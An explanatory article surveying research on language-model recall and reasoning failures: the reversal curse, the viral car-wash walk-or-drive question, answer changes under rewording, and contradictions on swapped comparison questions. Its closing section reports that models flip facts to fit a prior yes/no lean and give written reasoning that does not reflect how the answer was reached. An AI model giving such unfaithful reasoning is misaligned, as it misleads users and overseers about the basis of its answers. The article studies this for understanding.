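In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it couldn't name Tom Cruise. Both questions are unambiguous, and the same fact answers both. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the exchange in *The Reversal Curse*, whose title has become the usual name for the failure. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text can often get from A to B but not from B to A.

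"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4's recall in both directions, using the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. When asked for each celebrity's mother and father, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. When given the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap on those pairs is 100% against 33%, wider than the 79% against 33% in the paper's abstract.

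The two questions aren't symmetrical, because a person has one mother but a mother can have several children. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by asking ten times and counting a success if the celebrity came up at least once. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) rebuilt the test with a list of all the parents' children, so that any child of Joe Jackson counts, not just the one on the celebrity list. In the original test, allowing ten tries inflates GPT-4's score, while rejecting a correct sibling unfairly lowers it.

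GPT-4 might also have declined to name the children because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, including most celebrities' parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran the test on Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These models also named parents much more often than children.

### Invented celebrities

The celebrity test can't establish the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contains. So Berglund and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new text. They used GPT-4 to invent people who could not be in any model's training text, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. They included another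 30 facts in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed.

The largest GPT-3 model gave these shares of correct answers to newly worded questions:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

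A model that scores zero might still consider the right name slightly more likely than others, so the researchers also gave it a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. As far as this test could detect, reading 30 times that Daphne Barrington directed the film did not help the model connect the film to her.

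Fine-tuning on short, made-up sentences is not much like pre-training on the web, but Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grosse and others that found a similar result for pre-training. That study used a different method, estimating how much each training text had influenced a model's answers. It found that texts with A before B raised the likelihood of B following A far more than texts with B before A did.

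### What one sentence trains

The likely cause is next-token prediction. Take the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and call the part up to "is" A and her name B. The probability of the whole sentence is

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and training on the sentence raises both factors. Text about Tom Cruise's mother becomes a little more likely, and so does "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as its continuation. But the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" depends on the probability of "Tom Cruise" after her name, and nothing in the sentence trains that. Berglund and colleagues suggest, as a sketch and not a tested theory, that the update changes what the network stores about Tom Cruise without changing what it stores about his mother.

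A sentence that starts with Pfeiffer's name would train the model to recall Cruise from it, but people rarely write one. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an article by The Decoder that the training text probably describes Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother far more often than it describes Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

In principle, the forward fact is enough to answer the reverse question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that person a is the child of b is

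P(a | b) = P(b | a) P(a) / Σₓ P(b | x) P(x)

where x runs over every candidate. In words, you go through everyone you can think of, ask who each one's mother is, and keep those for whom the answer is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. That is a lot of work to do before the first token of an answer, and next-token training on the forward sentence gives the network no reason to learn it.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation with a different kind of training that hides some words in a passage and has the model fill them in. If the hidden words sometimes include A, the model gets practice at recovering A from B. After this training, a model called BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities, and Google's small Gemma 3 correctly answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid A, both scores fell to 0%. So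 to answer reverse questions, a model needs practice at predicting A as well as training text in which A and B appear together.

Models that don't work from left to right have the problem too, but less severely. *DiffER* (2026) gives results for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order. After training on questions of the form "A's parent is whom?", the model answered them correctly 92% of the time, but answered the reverse question, "Who is B's child?", correctly only 47% of the time. It scored just 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the trained question, so direction wasn't the only difficulty.

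### The same fact in the prompt

The failure nearly disappears when the prompt states the fact. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked about it in the other. Three of the four model sizes got every question right, and the smallest scored at least 96%. Researchers call information given in the prompt in-context knowledge, and information stored in the model's parameters, or weights, in-weights knowledge.

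Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting and fine-tuning more systematically, using the same invented celebrities and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured the probability the model assigned to the right name and to three wrong ones, given the description. When the whole training set was in the prompt, the right name nearly always had the highest probability. When they fine-tuned the model on the same text instead, the right name almost never did, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model favored the names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the description. Part of the failure is therefore a bias toward the wrong names, in addition to the missing link to the right one.

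Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals in a second set of facts, about 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names. Those facts supported one another. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Real facts usually come with this kind of support, so the invented celebrities are close to a worst case for reversal.

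These results make it hard to argue that the models don't grasp that the relation runs both ways. If GPT-3 can read that Daphne Barrington directed a film and then name the film's director, it can apply the rule. Retrieval fails because the reverse question doesn't bring up the stored fact to which the rule would apply. This is still a weakness in how models learn. A person who reads about Barrington could normally answer both questions, but training prepares the model for only one.

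A model also has to learn how to use a fact in its context. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on simple relations like "Plato taught Aristotle". The models almost always failed on reversals they hadn't seen. They did very well when the software put the original statement back into the context, along with some irrelevant ones. But this depended on training examples that showed a fact and its reverse side by side. Without those examples, the models got only about 12% right, even with the original statement in the context.

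This is why web search should help a chatbot with such questions. A search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds pages that mention her famous son, whichever name comes first, and the model can then read the answer from its context. But the experiment was easier than real search because it always supplied the right statement.

### Teaching the other direction

The obvious remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The Cruise sentence would become roughly "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". This greatly improved recall in the reverse direction. They also explain that a bigger training set wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts come up so rarely that even trillions of tokens will contain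 many of them in only one order.

Lampinen and colleagues had a model write the extra text by prompting it to list rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training documents. When they added these to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning did about as well on the celebrities as putting all the training documents in the prompt. In effect, the model made the inferences in context, where it is good at reversals, and was then trained on them.

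*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a statement by swapping A and B is not always valid, and that a proper reversal needs the inverse relation, such as "son" for "mother". A model that learned to swap everything would infer from "Tom Cruise is an actor" that any actor is Tom Cruise.

A model trained on a fact in both directions may not learn a single fact that it can use both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the network's activations for a fact and its reverse after successful training and found them far apart. They conclude that the model probably stores the two separately, though their method would miss a more complicated link between them. If they are right, this kind of training adds reversed facts one by one, and the model may still recall other facts in only one direction.

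According to a 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, all the proposed methods aim to show models facts in both directions, but at least one newer design does not. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the failure to the way transformers represent concepts, and report a design that avoids it without specially reversed data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual design and changed the training data, which raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the problem with such data. The reversal curse is therefore avoidable in left-to-right models, contrary to what earlier research had suggested, but nobody has shown that these methods work at the scale of a leading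 chatbot.

### GPT-5, with and without reasoning

Later models still have the problem, but it is much milder. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, which Calderon and colleagues ran without search, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions.

That 9-point gap isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's in 2023. GPT-4 was tested on celebrities and their parents, an extreme case because one name is famous and the other is obscure. The Wikipedia test also defined "reverse" by the order in a single article, and other pages in GPT-5's training text may well give the same fact in the opposite order.

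With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 gained 12 points on the direct questions and 19 on the reverse ones, which cut the gap to about 2 points. When the test was multiple choice, the models did about as well or better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it. But a model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question using only the forward fact. If "Oasis" is one of the options for who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played. The result supports the view that the problem is retrieval, but it doesn't show that the network has stored a link from the club to the band.

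Reasoning can work the same way. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities and trained it to reason about what it had learned. In one published example, the question was about a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model carried out the search that Bayes' rule calls for, writing out candidates one at a time and checking each description against the question. It named Cassidy Hammond, recalled that this was an architect, and moved on to a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and many others.

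Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did clearly better, but still much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. It sometimes made mistakes when checking a candidate, and it could never find a name it didn't generate. The researchers had trained it to produce random names from a list of 120, so that each had some chance of coming up, but a model asked to name an obscure woman's son has far more candidates to consider.

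GPT-5 probably gained more from reasoning because real facts can be recalled by more routes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that reasoning helps models recall even single facts that need no logical steps. However, if the reasoning includes a made-up related fact, the final answer is more likely to be false.

Tom Cruise is no longer a good test case. *Exercise*, from the online course Zero To Mastery, notes that the 2023 paper led many people to write that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, and later models have trained on that text. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a set of instructions on the forum site GreaterWrong, recommends using minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. You first check that the model can name the parent, then ask for the child in a new conversation, because in the same conversation the model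 could read the answer from its context. The Wikipedia test covered no models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so a check like this would be an easy way to test GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### The alphabet backwards

People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Berglund and colleagues note that most people recite the alphabet much more slowly backwards, and cite experiments in which people found memorized lists harder to recall in reverse. To find the letter before Q, many people start a few letters earlier and recite forward until they reach it, much like Gemini going through names until one fits. Calderon and colleagues similarly compare the models' difficulty to having a name on the tip of your tongue, when a little effort often brings it back.

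The comparison supports the general point that memory can depend on the order of learning, and that failing to recall something doesn't prove ignorance of it. It is weaker for facts like the ones in these experiments. The alphabet is learned by rote, and you can't work out one letter from the meaning of another, whereas "mother" and "son" are logically connected. The size of the effect also differs. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3, which gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Someone who had read 30 times that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" would surely have some idea who directed it.

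For real celebrities, the difference between people and models may be smaller. Many film fans who once read the name of Tom Cruise's mother would probably not recognize "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" on its own. A comment posted with the GreaterWrong instructions describes how to test this fairly by asking one large group of people who Cruise's mother is and a separate group who Pfeiffer's son is. The groups have to be separate for the same reason the chatbot needs a new conversation.

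## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

Some questions depend on a fact so obvious that nobody bothers to state it, whereas naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son requires a fact that few people know. On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted such a question, which he had put to several chatbots. He told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking.

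The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The reader has to infer this, and also that the car is presumably at home. In the questions that mention December without giving a year, the model has to guess which year the user means, but here it only has to notice what the errand requires.

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 meters, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up nearly gives away the answer, but the model could use the hint only because it had the knowledge that the car has to be at the car wash.

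### Fifty-three models, ten tries each

Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, ran a larger test within days. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model received no system prompt and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

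| Times right out of ten | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok 4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 with reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, all Llama and Mistral models |

Most of the models gave the same wrong answer every time. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5 was right seven times while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were.

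Several models' results changed between the two rounds. Kimi K2.5 was right on the single try in the first round but only five times out of ten in the second. GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar was right at first and then wrong all ten times. In both rounds it gave much the same argument, that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 meters. It recommended driving in the first round and walking in the second. Sonar Pro's correct answers used the same argument, so at least two of the 11 models that passed the single try did so for a reason unrelated to where the car was.

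When the car wash is farther away, a model can more easily give the right answer for the wrong reason. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll, the car wash was 8,500 meters away and "drive" won 44 of 46 votes. The reason Amazon's Nova models gave, for example, was that the walk would take too long and tire the user out.

Opper has a commercial interest in these results because it sells tools for adding context to prompts, a remedy Wunderlich recommends. But the company has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

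### What 10,000 people answered

Many readers objected that people would fail the question too. Opper had the survey company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same question and two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is better than 46 of the 53 models did (Wunderlich's article gives the number as 48, which doesn't match its table) and close to GPT-5's seven out of ten.

The survey probably understates how well people do when they pay attention. According to people who discussed the result online, Rapidata places short surveys in mobile apps and games, where users can answer a question instead of watching an ad. They gain nothing by answering correctly, and some will tap whichever button is nearer. But random tapping is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers, and some people probably read "50 meters" and chose "walk". If everyone who read the question had chosen "drive", 57% of respondents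 would have had to tap at random to bring the share choosing "drive" down to 71.5%.

Careful readers do much better on questions of this kind. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to judge 100 everyday choices that each depend on an unstated requirement. The annotators respected the requirement in 96.5% of their ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

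### The pull of a short distance

One explanation for the wrong answers is that training text often recommends walking short distances because it is healthier, cheaper and less polluting. On this view, "50 meters" suggests "walk" so strongly that the purpose of the trip has little effect on the answer. Nobody has traced the answers to particular training documents, but the models' stated reasons are consistent with this explanation. In Opper's raw data, a model that answered "walk" all ten times repeatedly cited the short distance, fuel and the environment. Jo found that about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers relied on distance alone and another 20% added fuel or the environment. The remaining 10% stated that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

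A model can produce reasons that had nothing to do with its answer, so it is better to change the distance and see what happens. Li and colleagues did this with seven open models at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. At each distance d they computed a score,

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favors walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two scores rose and fell together:

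s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ

The shift δ was negative and roughly constant for each model. For a coffee shop 10 meters away, Qwen3-32B favored walking by about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, it still favored walking by about 130 to 1. It switched to driving at 2 kilometers for the car wash and at 5 kilometers for coffee. Six of the seven models behaved this way, with the switch for the car wash somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The purpose of the trip did affect their answers, but only as one consideration to weigh against distance, when it should have settled the matter. The pattern was the same for filling the tank at a gas station. (A third errand, replacing a flat tire, is a poorer test, since driving on a flat is a bad idea in itself.)

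The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving to the car wash in all six wordings, but its score changed with distance in much the same way. It was right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 meters away. In Opper's test, which used a slightly different question and asked for reasons, the same model chose "drive" only once in ten tries.

### An odd question

Another explanation is that the question is odd, like the one about whether mammoths were alive in December. Someone whose dirty car is in the driveway doesn't need to ask how to get to the car wash, so a model may conclude that the car is already there, or that someone else is bringing it. Claude Opus 4.5 advised one user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", which would be good advice if the car were already there.

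If this were the main cause, telling the model where the car is should correct the answer. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile saying the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The share of right answers rose from 0% to 30%. So uncertainty about the car's location may account for some of the errors, but the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 tries.

The profile was background information in the system prompt, and the model may have given it less weight than the question. Users have reported better results from mentioning the driveway in the question itself, or from telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it is taking an intelligence test. These reports are casual, but the second supports the oddness explanation, because the test gives the model a reason for the strange question without adding any facts about the car.

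Li and colleagues' broader results fit both explanations. Across ten models, answers were correct 73% of the time when something had to be at the destination, as the car does here, and 92–100% of the time for other kinds of requirement, such as a load too heavy to carry. People also have the least reason to ask questions of the first kind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test errands that someone might sincerely ask about but that still require bringing something along.

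### Whether the model thinks first

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes the company's scientist Chris Hay, who blames too little reasoning for the failures. He observed that failing models are usually small or have their "thinking" switched off. Opper's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

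The content of what a model writes before it answers seems to matter more than the length. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, a format people use to prepare for job interviews. This instruction added no facts about the car, but it raised the share of right answers from 0% to 85%. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the reply contains "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is the natural continuation.

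Jo tested the same instructions in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when Jo placed them inside the 60-line system prompt of an interview-coaching app, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied that 2027 was next year before it wrote out the date.

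Answering too early can't be the whole problem with the long prompt. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after giving the answer. The long prompt also included an instruction to play a job candidate, which may have shifted the model's focus away from the errand.

### When walking is the right answer

A model could also get the original question right by always recommending the car. Li and colleagues point out that someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk, and that a model that still answers "drive" hasn't considered what the trip requires. So they wrote each of their 100 questions in two versions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. Each model's score was how often it respected the requirement when it applied, minus how often it did so when it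 didn't apply.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human annotators | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but when a version of the question had none, it still answered as if there were one almost a fifth of the time.

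*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it recognized the problem and declined only 55% of the time. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Those rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that fooled a strong model.

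Wu and colleagues instructed two models to check first whether the task was possible, and both models' scores improved. But every request in their collection was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, using their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement (0.04).

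Wu and colleagues also returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request. When asked about the underlying fact on its own, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports the view that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. However, this test leaves out every case in which a model never noticed the problem, where missing knowledge would be more likely.

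Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the activations of two small open models. A simple statistical test on the activations correctly identified whether a requirement applied in 88–95% of cases, but the signal it detected was only weakly related to the models' answers. They also reported that reasoning makes four leading models apply requirements in almost every case, so that at most 22% of their answers were right when no requirement applied. This second result is doubtful because another model graded the answers. In *The Model Says Walk*, a model grader that had been told the requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement was absent. When software extracted each choice instead, asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

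### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, January 2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues changed only the numbers in a different puzzle. Its template is "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters," and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The reader has to infer this, and to assume that all the children have the same parents.

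The researchers tried four pairs of numbers, none above seven. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered each pair 60 times. It was almost always wrong with one pair and almost always right with another, whether or not the prompt encouraged it to think carefully. An average over the four pairs would hide this. A model that always fails on half the pairs and always succeeds on the rest scores 50%, the same as random guessing between two answers, even though its result on each pair never changes.

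To find out whether one of the steps was too hard, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer, M + 1. The models solved these whatever the numbers were. So they could count Alice as a girl and add one, but didn't reliably do so when asked about her brother's sisters. The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognize the same problem when the numbers change. They have no explanation for why one pair of numbers should be so much harder than another, whereas it is easy to see why a longer distance makes a model more likely to recommend driving.

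The study also covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini. The reasoning models did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still varied sharply with the numbers used. All these models were available by early 2025, so the study can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have the problem.

### Newer models and the car wash

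In an undated Opper poll with a reworded question, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 answered "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash. Claude's answer also described it as "a classic trick question". Smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Mini still fail. It was among the 22 of 35 models that answered "walk" in Opper's poll *I Want to Wash My Car*.

Models may get some answers right because the question is well known. IBM's Marina Danilevsky said that the example no longer works because "it's been learned", and in another poll by Opper, one model cited articles about the test to support its answer. GPT-5.4 chose "drive" in that poll, but in Li and colleagues' test, which used the models as they were in July 2026, it was right only 47% of the time on questions where something had to be at the destination. When the errand was having new tires put on a car across the street, the ten models chose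 "drive" 46% of the time on average.

None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. A good test would use an errand that hasn't gone viral, such as getting a riding mower to a repair shop 50 meters away, and pair it with one where walking is right, such as picking up a spare blade from the same shop.

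## How often rewording a question changes the answer

The car wash and seahorse emoji questions became famous because models got them wrong, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common inconsistent answers are. For that, they need hundreds of questions chosen without regard to whether models get them wrong, several wordings of each, and a rule for when two answers count as different.

The July 2026 paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, which ran with random sampling off, meets these conditions. Its questions come from four standard tests: SimpleQA (short, mostly obscure facts), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). On the two factual tests, a panel of four models marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted.

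### Three ways to count a change

The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording gets a different mark from the most common mark across the paraphrases. A set of wordings is in conflict if its answers get at least two different marks. The third measure is the gap mentioned earlier, between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording and the share answered correctly in all of them.

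Conflicts and the gap both grow with the number of wordings. Suppose a model has the same probability p of being right on every wording of a question, independently of the others. The chance that n wordings produce both right and wrong answers is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) would have a conflict rate of about 34% across eight wordings, assuming its errors are independent. Its mismatch rate, the share of answers that differ from the majority answer, would be only about 5%, because one stray answer doesn't change the majority.

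### What a small drop in accuracy can hide

GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording. Its score fell 2.3 points, to 6.8%, when it was judged by its most common result across the paraphrases. But the mark changed for 21.8% of the questions, and 39.8% of the sets were in conflict.

When questions were reworded, GPT-3.5 lost 41.5% of its right answers, or 3.8% of all questions. It also gained right answers on 1.6% of the questions it hadn't answered correctly before, or 1.5% of all questions, which leaves a net loss of 2.3 points. These gains and losses account for only about 5 of the 21.8 points of change. In all the other cases, GPT-3.5 switched between a wrong answer and no answer, so most of the instability was in whether it attempted an answer rather than whether it got the fact right.

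GPT-4.1, which had the highest score on SimpleQA, was steadier:

| Test | Right in original wording | Right by majority | Mismatch rate | Right in at least one wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 96.5% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 96.5% | 84.6% |

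Rewording the SimpleQA questions hardly changed GPT-4.1's score, because about 4% of its answers went from right to wrong and about 4% went from wrong to right. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered only about half correctly in every wording.

The last column is the least reliable. For GSM8K, another table in the paper gives 87.2% instead of 70.0%, and the reported conflict rate of 15% fits neither figure. One bad paraphrase can also spoil a whole set. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% changed the problem and were spread at random, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one bad paraphrase. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%.

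Marking answers only as right or wrong misses some changes, because two different wrong answers get the same mark. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, two random wordings of a question have a 16% chance of getting different marks but a 24% chance of getting different numerical answers.

Developers may have trained their models on these well-known tests, which would favor the original wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also got some questions right only after they were reworded. GPT-4.1's majority answer was correct for 13.5% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally missed.

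Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of the Qwen3 model and found that larger ones were more consistent and that reasoning improved consistency on average across the four tests. But on SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes, including the largest, whose rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning probably helps more with a mathematics problem than with a fact the model has barely learned.

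They also had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering, hoping to recover facts that a model can produce only when the question is worded in certain ways. Six of seven models then gave more right answers. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong ones by 29, so it mostly guessed more. GPT-4.1 did better, as its right answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

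None of these rates applies directly to everyday questions. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, which probably makes models look less stable than they are on common knowledge. The study also includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

### GPT-5 and rewordings meant to cause errors

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tested the newer GPT-5 with harder paraphrases. They trained a small model to reword questions and rewarded it when the new wording led another model, Qwen2.5-3B, to a wrong answer. They then tested several models on the rewordings, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. They counted an error only if a judge model confirmed that the question's meaning hadn't changed.

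Across three tests, GPT-5 lost 6–10% of its right answers after one rewording. With five rewordings of each question, it got at least one wrong for 15–26% of the questions. The same figures for Qwen2.5-3B were 38–48% and 82–87%. Ordinary users should see lower rates, because they don't word their questions to cause mistakes. But the rewordings weren't tailored to GPT-5, and ones that were could cause more mistakes.

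GPT-5's errors also cluster on certain questions, which it gets wrong in many wordings, while rewording hardly affects many others. On the test with the highest rates of these errors, a single rewording caused an error 9.9% of the time. If errors were independent, five rewordings would cause at least one error in about 41% of cases, but the actual share was 26%.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. Individual participants often repeated the same errors, so inattention and random guessing can't fully explain them. These were reasoning problems, so the result may not carry over to questions about simple facts.

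### Yes to both, or no to both

A paraphrase shouldn't change the answer, but swapping the two sides of a comparison should reverse it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning. Unlike the questions about Tom Cruise and his mother, both questions in a pair depend on the same two facts.

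In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and in the published reply it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In the published reply to that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

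Arcuschin and colleagues counted a contradiction only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 points between the two versions of the question. The model also had to lean toward "yes" or "no" on that whole type of question, and this lean had to favor the wrong answer on the less accurate version.

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
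| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

The typical model changed its facts but not its argument in about half of the flagged pairs. For example, it might give one release date for a film in the first version and another in the second. The order of the names may affect which date the model recalls, but the researchers think it more likely that the model already leans toward one answer and produces facts to support it. They could partly detect this lean in the network's activations before the reasoning began, and in 18% of flagged pairs the model kept the same facts but changed its argument. They acknowledge that they haven't established the cause.

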